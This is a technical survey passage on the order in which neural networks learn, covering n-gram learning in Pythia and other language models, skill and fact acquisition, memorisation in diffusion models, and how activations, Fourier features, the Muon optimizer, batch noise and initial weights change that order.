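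Diffusion models eventually start to reproduce their training images, and *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens late. The paper analyses very wide networks with a fixed neural tangent kernel. Such a network learns structure of degree $p$ in a time proportional to $d^{\,p-1}$, so it learns low-order moments first. During training, the network sees each image many times with different noise. This creates a separate group of modes with small eigenvalues, which correspond to the noise around individual images. Fitting these modes leads to memorisation and takes a time proportional to $n/d$, where $n$ is the number of training images, so a larger training set postpones memorisation.

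On CelebA, the groups for different degrees can merge because the variances of real images fall off gradually. The division between general structure and memorisation remained, including in an ordinary U-Net whose kernel changed during training. That network trained on only 256 faces, and eventually 86% of the images it generated counted as copies of training images. When Urfin and colleagues added a penalty that suppressed the modes with small eigenvalues, the network produced no copies in 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and its test loss was no worse.

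## Language models learn short word patterns before long ones

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the word "cabinet" makes "is" the more likely next word, because "cabinet is" is much more common in text than "cabinet are". But the subject, "keys", requires "are". In most sentences the nearest noun is also the subject, so the two cues agree, as the background and the bird's shape do in the bird photographs. If language models learn text the way image classifiers learn images, they should learn pairs of adjacent words first and longer patterns later.

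### Word counts are moments

Testing this requires a counterpart of means and covariances for text. Belrose and colleagues get one by encoding each word as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the word. Their example has a vocabulary of two words, with "apple" encoded as (1, 0) and "pear" as (0, 1). A text of two words is then a list of four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$. Suppose that a collection contains these texts:

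| Text | Encoding | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| apple apple | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 10% |
| apple pear | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 50% |
| pear apple | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 30% |
| pear pear | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 10% |

The average of $x_1$ is 0.6, the share of texts that begin with "apple". A first-order moment is therefore the frequency of one word at one position. The product $x_1x_4$ equals one only for the text "apple pear", so its average is 0.5, the frequency of that pair. The covariance of the two entries is

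$$\mathbb E[x_1x_4]-\mathbb E[x_1]\,\mathbb E[x_4]=0.5-0.6\times0.6=0.14,$$

which measures how much more often "apple pear" occurs than it would if the two words were independent.

Belrose and colleagues prove that, for any vocabulary and any length of text, every moment of the encoded text is the frequency of some n-gram, and every n-gram frequency is a moment. The entries are all zeros and ones, so squaring one changes nothing, and the order of the n-gram is the number of different entries multiplied together in the moment. Their definition of an n-gram is wider than usual because it allows gaps between the words, as in "the … dog". They also prove that two collections of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to order $k$ still have the same moments up to order $k$ after the network turns each word into an internal list of numbers.

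### Testing Pythia on random text

This result let Belrose and colleagues repeat one of their image experiments on text, using random sequences that match real data only in their low-order statistics. They counted single tokens and adjacent pairs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. They used these counts to generate unigram text, which draws each token independently according to its frequency, and bigram text, which draws each token according to how often it follows the previous one. In bigram text, neighbouring words fit together, but the sentences don't make sense as a whole.

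They ran these sequences through Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training, including many from the first few hundred steps.

The loss on unigram and bigram text fell steeply to a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The low came earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. The loss never rose on text that matched the frequencies of three-token and four-token runs, although on three-token text it levelled off at about the time the unigram and bigram losses were rising.

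The first fall and the rise are what we would expect from the image experiments. A model that has learned only how often each token follows another predicts bigram text well. Once it has also learned longer patterns, it applies them to bigram text, which has none, and its predictions get worse. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, it raises the probability of "are", but in bigram text the next token depends only on "cabinet".

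The image classifiers showed no similar second fall. Belrose and colleagues attribute the language models' second fall to in-context learning, the ability to use patterns in the current text as well as those from training. A model with this ability can adapt over several hundred tokens of unigram text, where word order carries no information, and go back to predicting from frequencies.

They checked this by measuring the 12-billion-parameter model's loss at each position in a sequence, at six checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. At later checkpoints, it rose over the first few tokens, where random text still looks like real text, and then fell over the rest of the sequence. This fall appeared by step 1,000 on unigram text, but only after step 8,000 on bigram text. The evidence for the explanation is therefore a match in timing, and on bigram text the match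 isn't close.

The random starting weights made very little difference to the curves. A much longer warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate rises) did not consistently change their shape in the two small models that Belrose and colleagues retrained. In the smaller models, the loss on random text began to rise again late in training. They speculate that small models lack the capacity to keep their early n-gram knowledge alongside what they learn later. They left out n-grams with gaps, which would have required far more memory, so the experiments test only part of what the theorem covers.

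In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied the same period by examining the internal activity of two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints. They located the directions in that activity that carry a given property, such as a word's frequency or its part of speech, and measured how much of the loss gradient lay along them, compared with a control in which the labels were random. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient began to concentrate along the directions for unigram and bigram probabilities at step 16. For most grammatical and semantic properties, the concentration peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.

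| Pythia training step | Observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Gradient begins to concentrate on unigram and bigram probabilities | Wang and colleagues |
| 64–256 | Loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its first low | Belrose and colleagues |
| 64–1,000 | Gradient concentration peaks for most grammatical and semantic properties | Wang and colleagues |
| 1,024 | Loss on unigram and bigram text starts to fall again | Belrose and colleagues |
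| 143,000 | Training ends | |

The periods overlap, so a Pythia model starts learning grammar while it is still learning n-grams. Wang and colleagues also found that concentration on several n-gram statistics tended to rise again late in training.

### Interactions between several words

Adjacent pairs can't capture a dependence such as "keys … are", where any number of words may come between. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, measured order by the number of tokens that interact, wherever they stand. Suppose that a model has to fill a gap at position $i$. We can write its score for a candidate word $w$ as

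$$h_i(w)=\sum_{j}J_{ij}(w,s_j)+\sum_{j<k}J_{ijk}(w,s_j,s_k)+\dots,$$

where $s_j$ is the word at position $j$. In the first sum, each visible word raises or lowers the score by itself. These are two-body interactions, between one visible word and the candidate. The next sum contains three-body interactions, which depend on two visible words jointly. "Hot" and "dog" each say little about whether "mustard" fits the gap, but together they make it much more likely.

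To separate these orders, Rende and colleagues needed texts that contain interactions only up to a chosen order. They built a simplified transformer in which the weights that combine the words depend only on position, and each layer's output is squared before it enters the next. Squaring multiplies the contributions of the visible words in pairs, so the number of layers controls the maximum order. A model with $n$ layers can represent interactions among up to $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, or two tokens with one layer, three with two layers and five with three. They trained these models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then used them to generate new texts, which they call clones.

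They then trained an ordinary transformer with four attention layers to fill gaps in the real articles, and tested it on the clones throughout training. For about the first 20 epochs, its loss was similar on all the clones. The loss stopped improving after about 60 epochs on the clones with only low-order interactions, but kept falling on those with high-order interactions. So the transformer's early progress came from low-order interactions. They found the same sequence in GPT-style models, which predict the next token, and on a collection of short children's stories.

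The stages appear more clearly in an experiment with artificial data. Rende and colleagues generated sequences of 20 tokens whose probabilities depended only on four-body interactions, and trained a three-layer version of their simplified model on them. The loss levelled off at the value for the best two-body approximation, then at the value for the best three-body one, before reaching the four-body optimum. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, and the first layer's near the end.

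The cause resembles the saddles in linear networks. In a two-layer version, the gradient for the first layer's weights is proportional to both those weights and the second layer's weights, so it is zero when all of them are zero. The second layer also receives the input directly through a skip connection, so it can start learning immediately. This explanation depends on how the simplified model ties the order of an interaction to depth. Ordinary transformers don't have this restriction, so the experiment on Wikipedia text is better evidence about language models in general.

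### Three architectures, one sequence

All of these models are transformers, so the order in which they learn patterns might be specific to attention. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares transformers with Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. Both process text by updating a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. The researchers trained 18 new models, six of each design, on the same text in the same order. They also included existing Pythia and GPT-2 models, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

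They tested the models on words in ordinary sentences that don't appear in any of the training collections. For each word, they compared the probability a checkpoint assigned to it with its n-gram probability in the training text, for $n$ from 1 to 5. In every architecture, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first, followed by bigram, trigram and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with each other at 0.93 or more, even across architectures.

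N-gram probabilities of different lengths are themselves correlated, so the researchers also fitted an equation that separates their contributions:

$$\log P_{\text{model}}(w)\approx a\log P_1(w)+b\log P_5(w)+c\,S(w)+d.$$

$P_1$ is the word's frequency, $P_5$ is its probability given the four preceding words, and $S$ measures how similar its meaning is to the meanings of the words before it. The coefficients went through three phases:

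- **Phase 1:** $a$ rises sharply from near zero and $c$ rises with it, while $b$ dips slightly below zero.
- **Phase 2:** $a$ falls and $b$ rises.
- **Phase 3:** the coefficients change more slowly and begin to settle.

At the peak of $a$, the equation accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. After the earliest steps, it always accounted for at least half.

These percentages don't mean that a model computes its predictions from n-gram counts. A person with a perfect command of English would also give common words higher probabilities and expect familiar phrases to continue in familiar ways. The changes over time are more informative, because a model that merely became more accurate would have no obvious reason to move away from unigram probabilities just as it moved towards trigram probabilities.

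In larger models, $a$ fell further and $b$ rose higher. The equation fitted the largest Pythia models worst late in training, when they already scored higher than smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so they had probably begun to use cues that the equation leaves out. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later.

There is less evidence from Mamba and RWKV than from transformers. Michaelov and colleagues trained these models at only 130 and 169 million parameters, for 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. Their results show that models don't need attention to learn short word patterns before longer ones early in training. We don't yet know how larger models of these types, or ones trained for longer, behave.

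### What remains of the early predictions

Even late in training, the models in this study gave frequent words more probability than the 5-gram statistics did. Some of this excess may arise because $P_5$ is a noisy estimate, since most runs of five words are rare in any collection of text. A good predictor would compensate by relying partly on word frequency.

Evidence also comes from circuits inside the models, which are small sets of connected parts that perform one function. In 2025, Chang and Bergen found circuits in the Pythia models that predict the next token from the current token alone. Biderman and colleagues describe this work as showing that the models form such a bigram subnetwork early in training. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the subnetwork persists throughout training but appears to become less effective and less distinct from the rest of the network. They also cite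 a study of OPT, another family of language models, in which Voita and colleagues found neurons that respond only to particular n-grams, with more of them in larger models.

This resembles what Nakkiran and colleagues found in image classifiers, which kept their linear part while they learned more complicated functions. A model that correctly answers "are" in the cabinet sentence could therefore still contain a circuit that favours "is" after "cabinet". Other parts of the model would have to outweigh that circuit, and its existence alone doesn't determine whether they do so in an unusual sentence.

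Learning n-grams early may also help a model develop later abilities. Michaelov and colleagues cite studies in which models learned the n-grams of their training data before they developed attention heads that continue n-grams from the current text. These heads probably contribute to in-context learning, which would fit the order seen in the Pythia experiments. If later abilities do depend on the n-gram phase, training that suppressed it might delay more useful skills.

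### From word patterns to skills

N-grams measure the complexity of text, but users care more about skills such as translation and arithmetic. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acquire skills in a common order, which they call an implicit curriculum. They wrote 91 short tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites that chain simple operations. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming "running" and then capitalising it.

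They ran the tasks on models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints within the first trillion tokens of training. By their main definition, a task emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got 80% of the answers right. They compared models by rank correlation, which is 1 when two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

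The models first learned to copy text and answer easy questions about what a pronoun refers to. Next they learned to convert between upper and lower case, then to form plurals and verb endings, and then to translate and do other tasks that depend on knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and most of the composite tasks late or not at all.

The hypothesis also predicts that a composite task emerges no earlier than the skills it combines. This held in 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues count (though their task list contains only 38 composites). In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three cases before both. Composites that involve spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero accuracy. A task that never emerges can't come before its components, so these cases support the hypothesis only weakly.

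The three strongest exceptions all involve finding a first letter. The simple version of this task gives the model a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and asks for its first letter, while the composites give it a single word. The simple task may therefore be harder than the corresponding step in the composite. The people who design the tasks also decide what counts as a component, and a model may solve a composite in some other way.

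Agreement between models drops sharply under another definition of emergence. When Liu and colleagues timed each task by when a model reached 80% of its own best score on that task, the average correlation was 0.50, and the lowest was 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can pass this relative threshold early without being able to do the task. Fixed thresholds also have a problem, because the time at which a model passes one depends on how well it eventually does the task as well as on when it learns it.

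For example, suppose that a model learns two tasks at exactly the same speed, with accuracies

$$A(t)=1-e^{-t/T},\qquad B(t)=0.85\,\big(1-e^{-t/T}\big).$$

Both tasks reach 80% of their final accuracy at $t\approx1.6\,T$. Task A also reaches 80% accuracy at that time, but task B doesn't until $t\approx2.8\,T$. With a fixed threshold, task B therefore appears to emerge much later just because its final accuracy is lower. Models for which the same tasks are hard would then seem to learn tasks in the same order. Liu and colleagues also place all the tasks a model never learns at the end of its order, which further raises the correlation when two models fail at the same tasks. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore stronger evidence that models share a ranking of task difficulty than that they learn tasks in the same order.

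The models' internal activity contains some information about when they learn each task. Liu and colleagues extracted a representation of each task from a trained model, then predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar representations. The predictions accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the variation in most models. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points, so learning to combine skills seems to involve something that the components alone don't capture.

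Models learn copying early and arithmetic late, which fits most people's idea of simple and complex, but the study has no independent measure of how simple each task is.

### When a model learns a fact

Studying individual facts links n-grams more closely to knowledge. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used corpus statistics to predict when Pythia models would acquire particular facts. Each fact has a right answer and an alternative. For the capital of Australia, these might be "Canberra" and "Sydney". The model's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the alternative, and the model has acquired the fact once this margin rises above a threshold and stays there.

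Picozzi calculated the same kind of margin from unigram, bigram and trigram counts in the training text. Word frequency alone would probably favour "Sydney", while counts that include the preceding words might favour "Canberra". Picozzi used one set of facts to fit a formula linking these margins to learning curves, then applied it unchanged to new facts. It accounted for 78% to 79% of the variation in the new facts' margins during training. Its predictions of when each fact would be acquired were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, which was better than assuming the same acquisition time for every fact.

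Models with 70 million and 160 million parameters learned facts at different training steps, but by the time they reached the same loss on other text, they had learned nearly the same number of facts, with a median difference of about 2 out of 300. A larger model thus seems to go through the same stages faster. The largest model in this part of the work had only 410 million parameters, so these results don't cover the sizes at which models know most of what users ask about.

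### Simple, or merely frequent?

A run of words can never be more common than the shorter runs inside it, since every occurrence of "one of the" contains "of the". Each occurrence of a pattern gives gradient descent another chance to learn it. A network that learned frequent patterns first would therefore also learn short patterns before long ones, even if it had no preference for simplicity. This is the main rival explanation for the order in language models, and Biderman and colleagues' conjecture about common patterns extends it to simplicity biases in general. Theories that models first learn the skills needed most often in the training text make a similar prediction.

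Experiments on natural text can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because length and frequency always vary together. The Pythia results, the correlations with longer and longer n-grams, and Picozzi's predictions for real facts are all consistent with either one.

Results from Liu and colleagues hint that the frequency of relevant examples in the training data doesn't determine the order in which models learn skills. Two of the models they studied, Amber and Crystal, learned from very different mixtures, one mostly natural language and the other with much more code, but their orders of skills correlated at 0.87. If frequency set the order, we might expect a larger difference. However, both mixtures may contain the simplest patterns in similar proportions, and the researchers didn't count how often each skill occurs in them.

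Artificial tasks can hold frequency constant. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments with random bits, every term of the target took each of its two values half the time, so no term was more frequent than another. The network still learned the single-bit term long before the products of bits.

Picozzi ran a similar test with small language models on invented languages. Picozzi randomly assigned each fact either shallow evidence, where a low-order statistic is enough to identify the answer, or deep evidence, where low-order statistics don't distinguish the right answer from the alternative. In the first experiment, the quickest-learned facts took about 4.3 times as many training steps with the deepest evidence as with the shallowest. A follow-up tested three transformer designs on two new languages, with the same number of exposures to each fact. Deep evidence again delayed learning in all six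 combinations, by factors of 1.75 to 2.86.

So depth delays learning even when the number of exposures is equal. Frequency could still determine the order if we count combinations of cues rather than facts, but the staircase function is hard to explain this way. If an answer depends on a combination of four cues, a model may see the fact just as often but see each particular combination less often than it would see a single cue. However, the staircase function's extra terms make the four-bit product much faster to learn without making any combination of bits more frequent.

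Picozzi also found that deep evidence delayed when a model permanently favoured the right answer, but not when its margin started to move, whether towards that answer or away from it. So the models were responding to something about these facts before they could get them right.

The controlled experiments make it unlikely that frequency is the whole explanation. Frequency must still contribute in natural text, because a model can't learn a pattern that it hardly ever sees, but no experiment so far shows how much of the learning order in real language models comes from frequency and how much from pattern length. The delays that Picozzi measured were factors of about two to four. Common phrases are often a thousand or more times as frequent as rare ones, so frequency could easily outweigh length when the two conflict.

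### What public checkpoints show about larger models

The n-gram sequence appears in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and size has little effect on it except in how far the later stages go. The sequence also appears across different architectures and training texts, so it seems to depend mostly on the task of predicting the next token. A much larger model trained from scratch on this task would probably go through it too.

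This phase would probably also end very quickly. In Pythia, the loss on random bigram text stops rising after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the run. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, so nearly all of them come after this phase. No study here follows one set of models closely from their first n-grams to their last skills, so the connection between the order in which models learn n-grams and the order in which they learn skills is still an inference.

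The evidence on skills covers only models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The strongest current models can carry out long programming tasks and research calculations unlike any of the 91 tasks. Their developers don't publish the checkpoints that would show when those abilities appeared or what came before them. Many developers of open models release only the final weights, which don't show the order in which a model learned.

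Researchers can at least test whether a finished model still relies on short patterns. Michaelov and colleagues cite studies in which larger models, trained on more data, still chose familiar word sequences when the context called for something else, sometimes more often than smaller models did. Larger models therefore don't necessarily stop using the patterns they learned first. To find out whether the largest models also learn short patterns before long ones, a developer would need n-gram counts from the training text and a few dozen checkpoints from the first few billion tokens, which would cost little compared with the training run.

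## What changes or removes the order

Most of the networks described so far use ReLUs or similar activation functions, unprocessed inputs, small random starting weights, and gradient descent or Adam. For each of these choices, researchers have found a setting in which the usual order weakens, disappears or reverses, so the order does not hold for all neural networks. Most of the evidence comes from small models, where we can often calculate why a change has the effect it does.

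### Activation functions with a short reach

Once a ReLU switches on, it affects the output everywhere beyond that point. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that this long reach slows down the high frequencies. Their model has one input between 0 and 1 and $n$ ReLUs that switch on at evenly spaced points, and only the output weights $a_i$ train:

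$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\sigma\!\left(x-\tfrac{i}{n}\right).$$

Neighbouring units compute almost the same function, so the model can produce fine detail only when their contributions nearly cancel. For example, weights of 1, −2 and 1 on three neighbours give a triangular bump only $1/n$ high, while equal weights on all the units add up to a large, smooth curve. Weight patterns that affect the output more have larger eigenvalues, so the model learns the smooth curve much faster. Hong and colleagues prove that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as $n^4$, which is on the order of a hundred million for 100 units.

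They then replaced the ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If the hats are narrow enough, each unit affects only a small part of the interval and no cancellation is necessary. The ratio of eigenvalues then stays bounded no matter how many units there are. It is about 3 if we ignore the ends of the interval.

Hong and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Rahaman and colleagues trained a deep network on ten sine waves. The ReLU network's loss was still about $10^{-3}$ after 80,000 epochs. With the Hat function, the loss reached $10^{-22}$ after 800 epochs, and the network no longer learned the low frequencies first. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Hat networks also had larger starting weights, which can weaken the order by themselves. But in another experiment, both kinds of network started from equally small weights and were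 trained to reproduce a greyscale image. The Hat network captured fine detail that the ReLU network blurred. Networks with tanh or sine activations did show spectral bias, so replacing the ReLU doesn't always remove it.

Removing the order is a disadvantage when the data are noisy. Hong and colleagues added waves to a smooth target, much as Rahaman and colleagues had added them to MNIST labels. The ReLU network's error against the clean target again dipped before the network had fitted the high-frequency noise. The Hat network's error changed in much the same way whatever the frequency of the noise, so stopping training early would no longer filter out high-frequency noise in particular.

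### What an architecture favours before training

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*. They gave each network random weights, ran it on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting function by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well a standard algorithm could compress its outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

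ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations computed much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. Part of the reason is that multiplying a ReLU's input by ten just multiplies its output by ten, while multiplying a tanh unit's input by ten turns a gentle slope into a sharp step. Other components mattered too:

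| Effect on the complexity of an untrained network | Components |
|---|---|
| Lower it | ReLU-like activations, small weights, layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's activity), residual connections (which let a signal skip a layer) |
| Little or none | Width, size of the biases |
| Raise it | Other activations, large weights, depth, multiplying internal signals together |

Transformers contain components of both kinds. Teney and colleagues generated text from copies of the language model GPT-2 with random weights and found that the sequences were fairly repetitive. The sequences were more complex when the models used tanh or sine activations.

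These measurements describe untrained networks' preference for simple functions, which is separate from the order in which networks learn. The preference carried over to trained networks in one test, which involved classifying lists of integers by their sum modulo some number. ReLU networks could fit the training data for every version of the task but generalised only on the one that varied most slowly. Some networks with other activations generalised on all the versions when the researchers multiplied the activations' inputs by a suitable constant. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency and found it practically useless. Data never determine a function completely, so a network needs some preference to generalise.

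Which functions a network should prefer to learn depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used training to find good activation functions. They represented each activation function by its values at about 50 points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve performance on held-out data.

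For image classification, the search started from a ReLU and ended close to GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU already common in transformers, and accuracy improved little. When the network instead had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the best activations were irregular and improved accuracy, and networks that computed more complex functions tended to be more accurate. Learned activations also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. In such data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. These results suggest that ReLUs became popular partly because their bias toward simple functions suits image classification, but they concern finished networks, so they don't show the order in which the networks learned.

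### Changing the inputs

A network can also learn high frequencies sooner if its inputs already contain them. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, applied this to networks that take a position in an image or a three-dimensional scene and output what is there. Standard networks of this kind fail to learn fine detail. Replacing each coordinate $z$ with the waves $\cos(2\pi bz)$ and $\sin(2\pi bz)$, for many values of $b$, lets them learn it. The network can then produce a wave of frequency 50 just by passing on an input that already oscillates at that frequency.

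This changes the eigenvalues in a way that we can calculate for a linear model trained on the waves. A training step at $z'$ changes the output at $z$ by an amount proportional to the average of $\cos(2\pi b(z-z'))$. If the frequencies $b$ come from a bell curve centred on zero with spread $s$, the eigenvalue at frequency $k$ is

$$\lambda_k\propto e^{-k^2/2s^2}.$$

With $s=1$, the model learns a wave of frequency 10 about $10^{22}$ times more slowly than a wave of frequency 1. With $s=10$, it learns the frequency-10 wave at 61% of the speed of the frequency-1 wave. Tancik and colleagues show that an ordinary network trained on such inputs also has a neural tangent kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, and that the designer can adjust the kernel's width.

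If the kernel is too narrow, each correction affects only inputs very close to a training point, so the network fits its data quickly but learns little about the gaps between training points. Tancik and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the frequencies separately for each problem. The method suits inputs with a few coordinates. It would be hard to apply to the thousands of pixel values that an image classifier takes in, because the number of possible waves grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

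### Gated ReLUs, and a reversed order

In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean (2026) kept the ReLU but multiplied each unit's output by a gate, a triangular window that is zero outside a short stretch of the interval. Each output weight then affects only that stretch, much as with the Hat function.

The test was again a sum of ten sine waves, with 64 features and only the output weights trained. The last wave took 190,000 times as long to learn as the first with ordinary ReLUs, and 4.5 times as long with gates. When Dolean trained all the weights, the gated network learned all ten waves within 4,250 steps, while the ordinary network learned only the lowest-frequency one. Part of the difference arose because the model with 64 ordinary ReLUs couldn't fully represent the highest-frequency wave. Even after full training, it could reach only 58% of that wave's amplitude.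 Wang and Gu distinguish this kind of limit from slow learning.

Gates had a different effect when Dolean trained the same model to solve Poisson's equation, $-u''=f$. The loss for this problem measures errors in the function's slope instead of its height. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency $q$, so the loss weights an error at that frequency in proportion to $q^2$. The gated model has little frequency bias of its own to offset this weighting, and it learned the lowest frequency last, 11 times more slowly than the fastest one. With ordinary ReLUs, the slowest wave took only 2.2 times as long to learn as the fastest, presumably because the model's bias towards low frequencies roughly cancelled the loss's heavier weighting of high ones.

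More gates would not fix this, because the imbalance comes from the loss. Dolean instead used a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each gradient step to even out the speeds. It reduced the spread from 11 to 4.4 when all the waves had the same amplitude, but hardly helped when the amplitudes increased with frequency. The analysis covers only functions of one variable.

### Muon, an optimizer that evens out the gradient

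Muon also evens out the speeds, but it needs no knowledge of the problem. Developers have adopted it for training language models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. At each step, it takes the gradient matrix $G$ for a layer (combined with recent gradients) and splits it into singular values and directions:

$$G=USV^\top\quad\longrightarrow\quad\text{step}\propto UV^\top.$$

The diagonal matrix $S$ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient points along each pair of directions. Muon uses a fast approximation to set all the nonzero singular values to 1. If one direction has a singular value of 4 and another has 0.001, gradient descent moves 4,000 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both.

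Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show how this changes the order of learning in the two-layer linear networks studied by Saxe and colleagues. Gradient descent learns the stronger modes first, but when training with a simplified Muon on full batches, all the modes start together and the weakest finishes first. The two weights $a$ and $b$ of every mode grow at the same constant speed until their product reaches the mode's strength $s$. In units where that speed is 1, a mode that starts near zero is complete at time $\sqrt s$. In the earlier example, the weak mode ($s=1$) is complete at time 1 and the strong mode ($s=4$) at time 2.

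The network also no longer stalls near saddles, because the size of each step no longer depends on the size of the gradient. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified form of attention, where gradient descent learns one head at a time and the simplified Muon learns all the heads together. Both results assume that the starting weights line up with the patterns in the data.

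Learning everything at once seems to make it harder for a network to find structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, a step it was trained on, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on −2.

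### Noise brings the order back

If learning in sequence helps networks generalise, Muon's strong performance in practice is surprising. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) offers an explanation based on the noise in small batches.

For a single mode, Muon's step depends only on the sign of the gradient. Suppose that the true gradients of two modes are 4 and 1, and that small batches add random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noisy gradient has the right sign 66% of the time for the first mode and 54% of the time for the second. Wrong steps cancel right ones, so the average step is 0.31 for the first mode and 0.08 for the second, a ratio of almost 4 to 1. In general, for noise $\xi$ with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$ much larger than the gradient $g$,

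$$\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{sign}(g+\xi)\big]\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

The average step is again proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent, and stronger modes grow faster. The same noise does not change gradient descent's average step.

The order that returns is weaker than under gradient descent. In the model that Jacobs and Burkholz analyse, the noise shrinks as the loss falls. For modes of strength 4 and 1, their equations imply that the weak mode takes about 1.4 times as many steps as the strong one to be half learned, compared with 3.3 times under gradient descent. They show that adding layers widens this gap, and suggest that real batch noise may widen it too, because it is concentrated in fewer directions than their model assumes.

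In their simulations, small batches restored sequential learning in a linear network, with or without momentum (averaging over recent gradients). Another experiment shows that noise is responsible, rather than some other effect of small batches. On a task where only a few inputs mattered, full-batch training with a related optimizer fitted the data but missed the simple solution. It found that solution when the researchers added noise to the full-batch gradient.

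The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix substantially uses. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches led to lower effective ranks. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Effective rank at the end of training doesn't show the order in which a network learned.

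Small batches are not always enough, either. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between several kinds of input and output, leaving some combinations out of the training data. The network handled the missing combinations correctly when trained in batches with SGD, but not when trained in batches with the simplified Muon. According to the theory, the outcome depends on how large the noise is compared with the gradient, which varies with the task and the stage of training as well as the batch size.

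### Large starting weights

Even with gradient descent, linear networks do not learn simple functions before complex ones if their starting weights are large. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, a 2021 paper on very wide networks, explains that larger weights start the network close to a solution and far from the saddles that cause learning in stages.

We can see the effect by starting each mode of the earlier example at $a=3$ and $b=0$. The output is still zero, but the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, which is no longer small, so learning doesn't start slowly. The gap between $ab$ and $s$ shrinks at a relative rate of $a^2+b^2$, which is about 9 at first for every mode, regardless of its strength. The strong mode is half learned after 0.074 time constants and the weak one after 0.077. The table compares this with the other cases. Those with small initial weights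 start at $ab=0.001$.

| Training method and starting weights | Time to half-learn the weak mode, relative to the strong one |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, small and equal weights | 3.3 |
| Gradient descent, $a=3$ and $b=0$ | 1.03 |
| Simplified Muon, full batches | 0.5 |
| Simplified Muon, strong batch noise | 1.4 |

The relative size of the weights in different layers matters as well as their overall size. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that a linear network can stay in the lazy regime even with small weights if one layer's weights are much larger than the other's. *Get rich quick* (2024) finds that the effect is less predictable in nonlinear networks, where an imbalance can either suppress or speed up feature learning.

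With activations such as tanh, large starting weights make the untrained network's output vary rapidly with its input. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) reports that the order was hard to observe when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 10. The network fitted its training points but kept many of its initial fast oscillations between them, so it generalised poorly, while a network that started with small weights generalised well.

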